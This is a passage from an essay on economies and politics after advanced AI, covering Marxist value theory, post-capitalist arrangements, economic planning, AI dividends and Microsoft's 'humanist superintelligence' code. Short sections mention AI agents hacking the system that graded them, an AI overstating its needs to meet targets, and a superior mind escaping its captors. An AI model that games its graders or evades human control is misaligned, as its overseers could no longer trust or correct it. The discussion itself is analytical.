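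Even if Assadi is right about theft, property rights for AI systems would make Millidge's outcome more likely, because the systems could then keep and reinvest their earnings. The law would protect each person's property but not humanity's share of total wealth.

Enforcement is another problem. People now staff the courts and police that protect property. If machines took over that work, human owners would depend on a system they could neither run nor threaten. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some leverage through their ability to cause destruction. One reader replied in the comments on their essay that biological weapons endanger people far more than they endanger machines, and that states would have good reason to take such leverage away.

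### An economy without people

The law already allows capital that no person owns. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and nobody owns the foundation. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts and foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. American foundations must normally spend 5 percent of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. If AI systems made all the investment decisions and did all the work, such a foundation could accumulate wealth for centuries without a human worker or owner.

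Karl Marx would not have called a fully automated economy capitalist, even if private owners held the machines. In his theory, the value of goods comes from the human labour needed to produce them. Machines pass on the value of the labour that built them but add no new value. Profit comes from surplus value, the difference between the value workers add and their wages. Suppose a firm spends 80 dollars on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and its workers produce 20 dollars of surplus value. Its profit is 20 percent of its spending. If it spends 98 dollars on machines and materials and 2 on wages, the same ratio of surplus value to wages gives a profit of 2 percent, and with no workers the firm makes no profit.

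Branko Milanovic notes in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* that this seems counterintuitive at first, since the owner of an automated factory could surely sell its products for more than they cost. Marx could explain the profit of a single such factory, because he thought competition spread surplus value from firms with many workers to firms with few. That explanation fails when no firm has workers.

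Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* concludes that a world of self-replicating robots would have no surplus value and therefore no capitalism. It cites the media theorist Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who agrees that robots a firm buys outright are what Marx called dead labour. In Marx's account, workers own their ability to work and sell it for a limited time. But *Inhuman Power* (2019), which Kjøsen wrote with Nick Dyer-Witheford and James Steinhoff, argues that a machine with general intelligence could do the same, in which case capitalism could continue without people.

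The two sides disagree mainly about what "value" means. In the economy of Y = B × K, machines can make more machines than wear out, and whoever controls them keeps the difference. A Marxist can deny that this difference is surplus value, but the Marxist definition of value doesn't imply that owners would stop getting richer or that growth would end.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that further challenges Marx's view. Its workers are "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, which can do whatever the original person could do at a desk. Anyone with enough hardware can copy them. Suppose an em accountant earns 50,000 dollars a year and costs 1,000 to run. Copying it is profitable until competition between the copies drives the wage down to about 1,000 dollars, as in the robot calculation. People cannot live on such wages, so in Hanson's scenario they live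 on investments in an economy that might double every month or so, or on charity if they own nothing.

Emulated workers, or ems, might sell their labour for wages, choose between employers and run short of computing power if nobody hires them. An em economy could therefore have private ownership, profit and wage labour without any biological people. Automated factories with human owners would keep private ownership and profit but not wage labour. If capitalism means private ownership for profit, both arrangements would be capitalist, as would the self-perpetuating foundations. Only the em economy might be capitalist in Marx's sense, which requires wage labour. A Marxist who excludes it has to explain why a brain's work creates value but the same work by an exact copy of that brain does not.

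## Post-capitalist trajectories

Private ownership could survive full automation, but some writers on the left expect automation to end it. Their argument goes back to one of Karl Marx's notebooks, and several books in the 2010s revived it to describe a world of free goods and little work. Discussions of post-capitalism often treat four different arrangements as one.

### Four arrangements and how to tell them apart

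Under redistribution within capitalism, private owners keep the machines while the state taxes their profits and pays the money out, perhaps as a basic income. Under public or common ownership, the machines belong to a state, a city, a cooperative or the whole population. Abundance without prices means goods are so plentiful that nobody has to charge for or ration them. In techno-feudalism, a few owners control something everyone needs and live by charging for access to it.

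| Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the government repealed every tax, who would receive the machines' profits? | Private owners: redistribution | The public: public ownership |
| If everything were free, would it run out? | Yes: public ownership, with rationing or prices | No: abundance without prices |
| Can an owner refuse people something that would cost nothing more to supply? | No: abundance without prices | Yes: techno-feudalism |

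A basic income paid from taxes, however generous, is redistribution by the first of these tests. A society can also mix the arrangements, for example by giving away software while rationing land.

The economist Yanis Varoufakis popularised the word "techno-feudalism" in a 2023 book. He argued that online platforms now collect rent from sellers who have nowhere else to go, much as lords collected it from peasants. The critic Evgeny Morozov had already objected to such comparisons because, he said, technology companies invest and compete as capitalists always have. The spending on data centres in 2026 supports Morozov's view, because these companies have to replace equipment every few years to keep up with rivals, which lords did not have to do with their land.

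*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for an economy in which power depends on owning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But owning the means of production also brings power under ordinary capitalism. Stiefenhofer measures the shift in power by the share of income that goes to AGI labour and AGI-owned capital. In his simplest model, which has the same form as Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, the exponents alone fix that share, so the model assumes the balance of power instead of predicting it. For example, if the exponents on the AGI inputs add up to half the total, AGI receives half of all income, whether there are a thousand AGI workers or a billion.

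### From Marx's notebook to luxury communism

Marx wrote the passage now called the "Fragment on Machines" in February 1858, in notebooks he never meant to publish. Spence (2019) points out in *Marx against Marx* that the title comes from a 1964 Italian translation, and that the phrase "general intellect", which later writers made famous, appears only once in the passage.

In the notebooks known as the *Grundrisse*, Marx argued that large-scale industry builds science and skill into its machinery. The worker moves from doing the work to overseeing it as a "watchman and regulator", and wealth comes to depend more on accumulated knowledge than on hours worked. Yet capital constantly pushes labour time down while keeping it as the measure and source of wealth. Marx called this a "moving contradiction" and concluded that production based on exchange value would break down. Workers would have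 to take over their own surplus labour, and societies would then measure wealth by free time.

The journalist Paul Mason applied the idea to information technology in a Guardian essay, *The end of capitalism has begun* (2015). He argued that automation reduces the need for work, and that markets can't price information properly because they rely on scarcity and information is abundant. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income that would free people from having to take any job on offer. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) extended the promise of falling costs beyond information to energy, food, medicine and raw materials.

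These writers differ in emphasis, but together they suggest the following argument:

1. Machines take over nearly all the work that production needs.
2. The cost of producing one more unit of most goods falls towards zero.
3. Companies can no longer charge enough to make a profit.
4. Private ownership loses its purpose, and common ownership replaces it.

### Would cheap production end profit?

In *The 'Fragment on Machines'* (2013), a study of how Marx's ideas changed, Heinrich disputes even the claim that machines will take over. A firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Suppose a machine costs $20,000 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, adding $2 to the cost of each piece. If it saves an hour of work per piece, a firm that pays $10 an hour will buy it, but a firm that pays $1 an hour won't. This could slow automation where wages are low, but less so as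 machines get cheaper.

The claim that costs fall towards zero is most convincing for information. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so if anyone could copy it legally, competition would push its price close to zero. But the first copy may be expensive. Suppose a program costs 100 million dollars to write and 2 million people would pay 60 dollars each for it. With copyright, the company makes a profit of 20 million dollars. With free copying, it loses its whole investment, and someone else has to pay for the next program. Mason recognised that companies would defend themselves by forming monopolies. Cheap copying can therefore lead to free goods or to techno-feudalism, and the law strongly influences which one results.

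Developers can copy a trained AI model cheaply, but generating each answer uses chips and electricity, so AI is not a good that costs nothing to reproduce. Food and houses also need materials and land.

Profit can survive even when goods become very cheap. Heinrich shows that Marx himself explained how in *Capital* (1867). Suppose workers need four hours of an eight-hour day to produce the value of their wages, and the employer keeps the value they produce in the other four. If the goods that workers buy come to need half as much labour to make, two hours cover the same standard of living, and the employer keeps the value produced in the other six. Each product contains less labour than before, but the employer gets more surplus value from each day. Heinrich adds that Marx wrote the Fragment during an economic crisis that he expected to bring down capitalism. The crisis soon passed, capitalist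 production emerged stronger, and Marx dropped the idea of a collapse.

This answer assumes there are still workers. Without them, profit would disappear only in Marx's special sense of the word, and that would give the owners of a growing stock of machines no reason to give anything up.

### How would capital come to an end?

The step from unprofitable companies to common ownership is the weakest. Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, notes that Bastani calls his future "inevitable" but also insists it is a political project. Bastani admits the politics it would require "remains unclear". Gordon, a Marxist, complains that neither Bastani nor Srnicek and Williams explain how people without work would take control of technology from the companies that own it.

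Gordon also doubts that a basic income would weaken capital, since the money would come from wage labour employed for profit. That objection would be much weaker under full automation, when a tax on machines could pay for the income. Automation would not undermine Gordon's other point, that companies could treat a basic income as a dependable source of customers and borrowers, and lend people money against their future payments.

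There is also a conflict within the argument, because full automation would take away the power to strike just when people would need it to change who owns the machines. According to *the end of capitalism has begun*, ZNetwork's reprint of Mason's essay, strong unions in earlier booms kept companies from simply cutting wages, which forced them to innovate. Mason sees no such pressure today. Votes, protest or a split among the owners might replace strikes, but the argument depends on one of these succeeding and doesn't show that it would.

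Sweden came close to trying a gradual transfer of company ownership. In 1976 its main trade union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner. Large companies would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits every year to funds run by the unions. If profits were 10 percent of a company's value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished the funds in the early 1990s.

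The same rule would work faster if the economy grew explosively. If a company's annual profits were 50 percent of its value, the funds would own half of it after about seven years. The mechanism is simple, and the difficulty is keeping a majority in favour of it for long enough.

### What would stay scarce

Land stays scarce because machines can't make more places in the centre of a city. Energy and computing power are also limited at any given time. If people could use AI agents for free, demand for computing power might have no natural limit, because anyone could always run another thousand copies. A society with plenty of computing power by present standards might therefore still have to ration it.

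Some goods become plentiful. The writer Robert Levin coined the word "agalmics" for the study of how people produce and share goods that are not scarce. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman* (Marszalski, 2021) discusses his example of a programmer who gives away software and gains users who report its faults. Levin counts knowledge, satisfaction and recognition as the profit from such exchanges.

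But recognition is scarce too, because only one musician can be the most admired. In Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, people live without material want but compete for reputation points, and those who are already popular find it easiest to earn more. People would still compete for recognition if goods were free, but those who lost would no longer go hungry.

The Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, is a popular picture of abundance without prices in the AI industry. Its citizens have no need to work or use money, and superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the novels the best picture of a future after AGI, that Elon Musk described himself as a utopian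 anarchist of Banks's kind, and that Dario Amodei cited *The Player of Games* in an essay on the benefits of AI. For Sam Altman, it cites only commentators who link him to the Culture.

Boucher and McAvan find it odd that opponents of trade unions admire a socialist's utopia. They argue that the novels help executives justify disruption now by pointing to abundance later, and imagine wise machines replacing democratic politics. But an executive's favourite novel is weak evidence of what they will do with their company. The novels also begin long after the Culture has given up money, so they explain no better than Bastani does how private owners would lose control.

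### Frase's four futures

In his 2011 essay *Four Futures*, which he later expanded into a book, the sociologist Peter Frase assumes that machines do all the necessary work. He then asks whether energy and materials are abundant or scarce, and whether people share what the machines make as equals or an elite controls it. He avoids predicting which arrangement will win.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
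|---|---|---|
| Abundance | **Communism**: abundance without prices | **Rentism**: techno-feudalism |
| Scarcity | **Socialism**: public ownership, with limits on consumption | **Exterminism**: the rich protect themselves from people they no longer need |

Frase has no corner for redistribution within capitalism, because he assumes that capitalism has ended. It belongs between the two columns, since taxes can reduce inequality without removing the owners. Public ownership doesn't guarantee a place in the equality column, because officials who control all the factories can become an elite, as they did in the Soviet Union.

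Frase explains rentism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that makes any object on demand. If people could copy the machine freely, nobody would need to buy anything, but a company could collect money by licensing it and charging a fee for each design. Captain Picard would then pay a copyright holder for every cup of Earl Grey tea. Designers, advertisers, lawyers and guards would keep their jobs for a while, but machines could take over much of that work. If people then owed 100 dollars a month in fees and earned only 60, the owners would have to lend or give them the rest, though each owner would prefer to let the others pay.

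Frase regards this shortage of customers as rentism's basic problem. It is less serious than it looks, because owners could sell to one another, or stop selling and use the machines for themselves. He considers this possibility but suggests that owners might keep the system going for status and power over other people.

Employers and workers have always needed each other, but exterminism also assumes that the rich no longer need anyone else. They retreat behind walls, and Frase fears that they might eventually kill the people outside. For that to happen, the rich would have to want it or feel threatened, rather than merely be indifferent, and the machines or soldiers under their command would have to obey.

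In the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation interview *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, Frase called the title's prediction a truism, since no social system has lasted for ever. It is no guide to when capitalism will end or what will replace it. He said political struggle would decide the outcome, as it did with the eight-hour day. He also doubted that capitalism with a strong welfare state could remain stable, because businesses eventually find the limits on their profits intolerable. If he is right, redistribution might be only temporary, followed by either public ownership or a return to weaker welfare states.

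### Can anyone plan an economy without markets?

If goods stay scarce, a society without private owners has to decide what its machines should make. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it couldn't do this rationally, because without private ownership there would be no market for machines and materials, and so no prices for them. A planner choosing between two ways to build a railway would have no common unit for comparing the steel one used with the labour the other used.

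The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set the prices. State firms would choose the cheapest method at the official prices and expand production until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The planning board would raise the price of steel when it ran short and lower the price when steel piled up. Near the end of his life, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

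Friedrich Hayek thought this missed the main difficulty. In a 1945 essay, he argued that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and constantly changing, and that much of it never reaches a statistician. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers use less of it without needing to know why.

A small example separates the two problems. Suppose a planner has 100 units of energy and 60 units of machine time. A batch of medicine uses two units of energy and one of machine time, and is worth 3 points to the public. A batch of food uses one unit of each and is worth 2 points. The best plan is 40 batches of medicine and 20 of food, worth 160 points. One more unit of energy would raise the total to 161, so the solution also gives energy a price of 1 point. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered in the 1930s that optimal plans contain such prices.

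Now suppose the manager of the medicine factory, wanting some energy to spare, claims to need 2.5 units per batch. The computer finds the best plan for these false figures, about 27 batches of medicine and 33 of food. The public gets only 147 points' worth of goods, and the manager is left with 13 unused units of energy. A faster computer would not improve the plan, because it would use the same false figures.

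For a whole economy, the calculation is much harder than in the example. With standard methods, computation can grow roughly as the number of products to the power of 3.5, so planning for a thousand times as many products could take about 30 billion times as much. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who favour planning by computer, answer that each product uses only a few of the others directly, which makes the problem far easier. Better chips and algorithms also make such planning more feasible. Frase blames the failure of Soviet planning on weak computers and on officials who wouldn't give up power, and AI would help only with the computing.

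AI may also reduce the knowledge problem. If machines produced everything, sensors could record how much energy each machine used, and a planner would no longer depend on what a manager chose to reveal. It would be harder to find out what people want. AI systems can predict purchases, but they learn to do so from choices people made when they had to pay. If everything were free on request, people would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

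An AI system that ran a factory might also learn to overstate the factory's needs if its training rewarded it for meeting targets. Someone would still have to decide how much medicine is worth relative to food, and more computing power would not settle disagreements about that.

Supporters of planning often point out that large companies already plan internally. Mises's followers reply that these companies use prices from outside markets to value their inputs, which a planner for the whole world could not do. Frase proposes a compromise in which everyone receives an equal right to use energy and resources and may trade part of it. This trading would produce prices without anyone needing to own a factory. Advanced AI strengthens the case for arrangements like Lange's or Frase's more than it strengthens the case for abolishing prices.

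Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* imagines both possibilities. Marszalski describes how its hero designs a central planning system out of a network of companies without staff, which can trade with ordinary markets. Later, algorithms called Economics 2.0 allocate resources so efficiently that capitalism collapses, but people can participate fully only by altering their minds so much that they are no longer recognisably human. The novel shows that a planned economy could solve the calculation problem and still have no place for people, though it is not evidence about what will happen.

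### Proposals to share the returns from AI

Recent proposals mostly concern redistribution or partial public ownership. Stiefenhofer suggests universal AI dividends and progressive taxes on wealth from AGI, and gives public ownership of AGI-driven industries as another option. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for discussion, including taxes on AI use and national funds that would hold stakes in AI companies. In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or give away.

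No country has introduced a national dividend paid from AI profits, but governments have tried most of the mechanisms with other sources of money.

| Mechanism | Nearest trial | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund that pays a dividend | Alaska has paid residents from its oil fund since 1982, 1,000 dollars each in 2025 | The public owns the fund, and people receive cash |
| Public fund that supports the budget | Norway's oil fund holds about 2 trillion dollars, mostly in foreign shares | The public receives profits from companies it doesn't control |
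| Direct public stake | The US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 | The state owns part of one company, and citizens receive nothing directly |
| Investment account for each child | A US law of 2025 provides 1,000 dollars for every child born from 2025 to 2028 | More people become private owners |
| Share of computing power | None on a national scale | People receive a resource instead of money |

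The payments so far are small. At a 7 percent annual return, a child's 1,000 dollars would grow to about 3,400 dollars after 18 years. At 20 percent, it would grow to about 27,000 dollars, but the holdings of rich families would grow at least as fast. A dividend people could live on would cost far more. Paying 10,000 dollars a year to each of about 340 million Americans would take 3.4 trillion dollars. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its value each year would have to hold 85 trillion dollars to cover that, more than two and a half times American GDP.

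Explosive growth would make such a fund easier to afford, provided that the public bought its stake early. Once AI companies had become much more valuable, the same money would buy a much smaller share of them. The Alaskan and Norwegian funds also drew on oil in territory where the state already had a strong legal claim to it. AI companies, however, can put their chips and legal headquarters in different countries, so a government that wants a share may have to bargain for it or act together with other governments.

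## Humanist trajectories

In a humanist trajectory, technology becomes very advanced, people keep authority over it, and its purpose is to help them flourish. A future can meet either of the last two conditions without the other. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people flourish, but AIs called Minds run the places where they live, so humans may not be in charge. A dictator whose obedient machines watch every citizen keeps human authority over technology, but nobody would call the result humanist, so "people" has to mean more than a few owners or officials.

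Writers have proposed three main ways to meet both conditions. People could enhance their own minds, or join them to machines, to keep up with what they build. They could build very capable AI that stays within limits and obeys humans. Or they could build many specialised tools that help people and institutions do more but are not meant to replace human thought in general.

### Enhancing people

Vinge devoted part of his 1993 paper to "intelligence amplification", which means reaching superhuman intelligence by improving people and their connections to computers. He thought this would be easier than building a superhuman machine, because designers could start from a mind that already works. One of his suggestions was chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs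 have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If other fields follow this pattern, working alongside machines will keep people competitive only for a while, and staying competitive after that would require changing the brain itself.

Noonan (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism?*, quotes Kurzweil calling the escape of thought from its biological limits "an essentially spiritual undertaking" and saying he believes free markets give technology the best chance of embodying widespread human values. But markets would sell enhancements first to people who can pay. Vinge feared that enhancing individuals would create a sinister elite. If each enhancement helped its buyers earn enough for the next, the gap between them and everyone else would keep growing. Some transhumanists, such as the social democrat James Hughes, want public institutions to guarantee equal access. Without some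 such guarantee, only the enhanced would keep authority over technology.

### Microsoft's bounded superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who runs Microsoft's AI division, set up a team there in November 2025 to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines this as extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would concentrate on particular problems and have limited autonomy, rather than being an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Suleyman gives three examples: an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis available everywhere, and cheap clean energy, which he predicts before 2040.

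According to NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control*, Suleyman also distinguishes containment, which means being able to set and enforce limits on a system, from alignment, which means making it act in humanity's interests. He puts containment first because nobody can steer what they can't control. He admits that no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee either. The work would also never end, because a system that keeps improving keeps needing new limits, and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part.

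Suleyman hopes that systems built for one field will be easier to contain. His main example is a Microsoft system that solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the gap would be smaller in a hospital. The system works by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it got its best results with one from OpenAI. The narrow tool therefore depends on a general model that somebody had to build and still has to contain.

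Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI restricted what Microsoft could pursue on its own. Microsoft has since announced seven new models, including its first reasoning model. TechRadar reports that when Suleyman presented them, he described the company's overall goal as advanced AI designed "to serve humans, not replace them". In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct and invited comments for six weeks. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that the Code takes precedence over the policies of the business running the model, which take precedence over the user's instructions. The Code also requires models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown.

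Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that models must not expand their own goals or hide their reasoning, and must fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. They must also communicate, even with other AI agents, in ways people can follow. Microsoft accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

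The Code is still mostly a plan. Microsoft has not trained any current model on it and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. It has begun to write tests for 15 behaviours, such as whether a model that is moving files stops when told to and doesn't undo the finished part on its own initiative. The published examples are synthetic conversations generated by one of Microsoft's models, so they are little guide to how an agent would behave with real access to a company's systems. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft also asked the public how to define "human flourishing" more concretely. Nobody can test whether the models serve that purpose until Microsoft has such a definition.

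Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the Code covers only the models Microsoft makes, not those it hosts for other companies. A customer who finds a Microsoft model too restrictive may be able to rent a less restricted one from Microsoft. The Code also gives Microsoft a great deal of authority, because Microsoft writes the central rules and neither businesses nor users can override them. This is reassuring when a rule forbids help with biological weapons, but it means that "human control" here is control by one company before anyone else.

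A company that has to make a profit may also find it hard to keep such promises. In his essay, Suleyman promises AI that supports and grows human roles. Yet he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, according to Faster Please's *AI’s superintelligence gamble*. Both could come true if new roles appeared as quickly as old ones vanished, but the essay doesn't explain how that would happen, and many customers would buy such a system to cut their wage bill. Gizmodo describes "humanist superintelligence" as a slogan under which Microsoft markets its AI ambitions. The commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but Microsoft would give better evidence of its sincerity if it declined to sell a profitable capability.

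Suleyman also opposes giving AI systems rights or letting them own assets. In Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'*, he warns that this could produce a "silicon species" that competes with people for resources. Assadi takes the opposite view on ownership and thinks AI systems with property would have a reason to respect human property. The Code states that Microsoft's models are not conscious, but the company concedes that the science is far from settled, so the statement is a design policy rather than a finding. If some future systems could suffer, keeping them permanently subordinate for human benefit would need a moral defence that Suleyman has not given.

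### Tools that complement people

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that pursuing a general, autonomous intelligence is itself a mistake. They object that this pursuit sets machines to compete with people, treats independence from human input as success, and concentrates money and decisions in a few hands. One of their examples is that Microsoft, which employed some of them, put a billion dollars in a single year into the development of GPT-3, an early large language model, by about 150 OpenAI staff.

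Proponents of humanist trajectories want technology that complements what people already do well and lets the people it affects help set its goals. They also want many approaches that build on one another instead of a single path. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example because computers were already better than people at this task, and the results help medical researchers do their own work. Wikipedia is another because it combines the knowledge of many contributors.

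The humanist tradition is as old as AI. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called for a symbiosis of people and computers, and he later funded the research that led to the internet. Douglas Engelbart started a project on augmenting human intellect, and in 1968 he demonstrated on-screen windows and the mouse. The approach therefore has successes greater than any yet achieved through bounded superintelligence or brain enhancement.

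Siddarth and colleagues also make an economic argument. Between 1947 and 1987, new technology in the United States created work for people about as fast as it displaced them, and labour's share of income held steady. Since then, it has displaced them faster than it has created work. They argue that the least useful machines are those about as good as a person. Suppose a worker costs 30 dollars an hour and a machine does the same job for 29. The employer saves one dollar an hour, while the worker loses the whole wage. A machine that did the job for one dollar would at least bring a large gain that others could share.

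Their expectation that general systems would prove unproductive now looks wrong. General-purpose models write most of the code at Anthropic, and even specialised tools often run on them. Their concern about who decides and who benefits doesn't depend on that forecast. A harder problem is that a tool complements people only while they do part of the job better than it does. A coding assistant, for example, stops complementing a programmer once it can do all of the programmer's work. Under full automation, this version of the humanist future would survive only if people deliberately reserved some tasks and decisions for themselves.

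### Would competition remove the constraint?

In 1993 Vinge considered whether built-in rules could keep a superhuman machine safe. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. Suleyman also acknowledges that less safe models may develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem.

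A simple game shows why this could happen even if every developer preferred safety. Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 points. Each can keep its AI under human constraint or drop the constraint to make the AI more capable. If both choose the same, they split the market equally. If only one drops the constraint, it wins 8 points and the other gets 2. Each unconstrained system also lowers each developer's score by 2 points, the expected damage from accidents or loss of control.

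| | B keeps the constraint | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the constraint** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever developer B does, developer A gets one more point by dropping the constraint, and the same is true of B. Both therefore drop it and get 1 point each, although they would each have had 5 if both had kept it. Good intentions don't help unless a developer is willing to lose to a rival who lacks them.

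The result changes if the constraint reduces capability only slightly. If an unconstrained system would win less than 7 of the 10 points, each developer does better by keeping the constraint, whatever the other does. Microsoft expects some loss, but customers may value control enough to make up for it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the system that was grading them, and few businesses would want an agent that might hack a supplier. Compton (2026), in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, also called for businesses to have more control over AI models. Customers will pay for an agent that stays within its instructions, but it is less clear that they will pay for reasoning that outsiders can read or for a limit on how general the system may become.

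An enforceable agreement could also make restraint stable, and it could restrict how developers build AI without slowing or stopping development. In the game, a player gains one point by dropping the constraint, so the expected penalty must exceed one point. The fine must therefore exceed 2 points if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 points, the value of the entire market, if they catch one in ten. Suleyman wants AI companies to be liable for harm as carmakers are for defective vehicles, which would work like a fine. But a court could not collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the court.

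Developers might enforce restraint themselves. Suppose they play the game repeatedly, and each would respond to a violation by permanently dropping its own constraint. Keeping the constraint is then in each developer's interest if the chance of another round is always more than 20 percent. The prospect of an intelligence explosion weakens this threat, because a developer who thinks that whoever wins now will win permanently has no reason to fear later retaliation.

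A large lead could work too. If A were so far ahead that it won 9 points even with the constraint, dropping the constraint would gain it at most 1 point and lose it 2. B would gain nothing by dropping its own constraint if its system still couldn't compete. But restraint may use up the lead. If it slows A's progress by a fifth, B closes a one-year gap in five years and a two-month gap in ten months. Microsoft can't rely on this method because it has only recently built its first reasoning model.

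The numbers are invented, and real developers disagree about the expected damage. A developer who considers its own system safe will expect to gain more from dropping the constraint than the table shows. Restraint also gets harder as the number of competitors grows. If each of ten developers independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping the constraint, the chance that all ten keep it is 35 percent. Industry-wide restraint is therefore much less plausible than restraint by one company, unless an outside authority changes the consequences of violations.

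Employers put similar pressure on complementary tools, because a firm that keeps people in jobs that machines could do more cheaply may lose to one that doesn't. Siddarth and colleagues note that tax rules favouring machines over workers add to this pressure, so governments could reduce it by changing those rules. They also warn that a race between the West and China would lower safety and privacy standards and centralise control in both.

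### Could a far superior mind stay subordinate?

Even if every developer kept the constraint, a sufficiently intelligent machine might escape it. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. In one of the captors' days, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to think, and would eventually offer helpful advice that also made escape possible. Noonan, citing Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec, argues that a superintelligence would probably be indifferent to people at best. Its needs and powers would be so unlike ours that we can't expect it to care about what we consider good.

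Noonan assumes that a machine's goals would grow out of its needs, as an animal's do, but developers try to train goals into their systems directly. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. That would make a loyal superintelligence possible but not necessarily likely, because developers still have to instil the right goal and can't yet reliably check that they have.

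The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and so keep asking. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing 10. Acting without asking gains 2 points on average. If the machine asks first and the owner always judges correctly, the owner stops the plan whenever it is bad, and the average rises to 6. Asking is better than acting alone as long as the owner is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But if the machine is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, asking is better only if the owner is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. Uncertainty therefore gives the machine less reason to obey when it understands its owner's interests better than the owner does.

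Another reply is to avoid building a single superior mind. Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies the long-term future of technology, describes many AI services that each do a limited job. Together they could far exceed human ability without any of them having a long-term goal. Suleyman's specialised systems follow a similar idea. The weakness is that customers want the services combined, and an AI agent is the cheapest way to do that.

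Siddarth and colleagues doubt that intelligence is one general quality, so they would question whether "a mind far above ours" means anything definite. But a system that surpassed people only at hacking and persuasion could still evade control. Subordination is therefore most plausible for systems with limited tasks and results that people can check. Good and Vinge imagined open-ended minds, and nobody has yet described a method of control that would keep working as such minds moved further beyond human ability.

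### Are the enhanced still human?

Enhancement seems to avoid this problem because the superior minds would be our own, but Noonan thinks it would remove the reason for socialism. He is criticising the proposal to combine Marxism with transhumanism, which James Steinhoff supported on the grounds that both see human nature as open to change. Noonan argues that people form societies because they have needs they can't meet alone. Caring for one another grows out of those needs, and socialism tries to organise that care fairly. Transhumanists, he argues, want to abolish the needs. A being that could create whatever it wished by thinking would not depend on anybody, so it would have no use for socialism or any other politics.

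Noonan would accept any technology that preserves the bodily needs that connect people, leaves them room to act for themselves, and doesn't abolish death, so he doesn't oppose medicine or longer lives. He calls milder enhancement a modern form of humanism and uses "transhumanism" only for complete escape from the human condition. His conclusion therefore follows partly from his definition, and it doesn't rule out a memory implant.

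Noonan also assumes too quickly that a being without a body would have no needs. Hanson's emulated workers have no bodies, but they need computing power, and as copies of human minds they would presumably want company. Even Kurzweil's enhanced people would need someone to maintain the machines they ran on. His objection applies fully only to a godlike being with no unmet needs, and most enhancement would leave people far short of that.

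Vinge wrote that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it once was. If each of fifty gradual upgrades preserved 95 percent of a person's concerns, only about 8 percent would remain at the end, even though the person chose every upgrade. Yet adults share few of the concerns they had at five, and we don't think that growing up destroyed the child. It matters more whether people can refuse an upgrade without losing their political voice, and whether enhanced people are still accountable to those who refuse. A merger with machines could be humanist if it met both conditions, but Kurzweil's free market does not guarantee them.

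### Is a bounded superintelligence a singularity?

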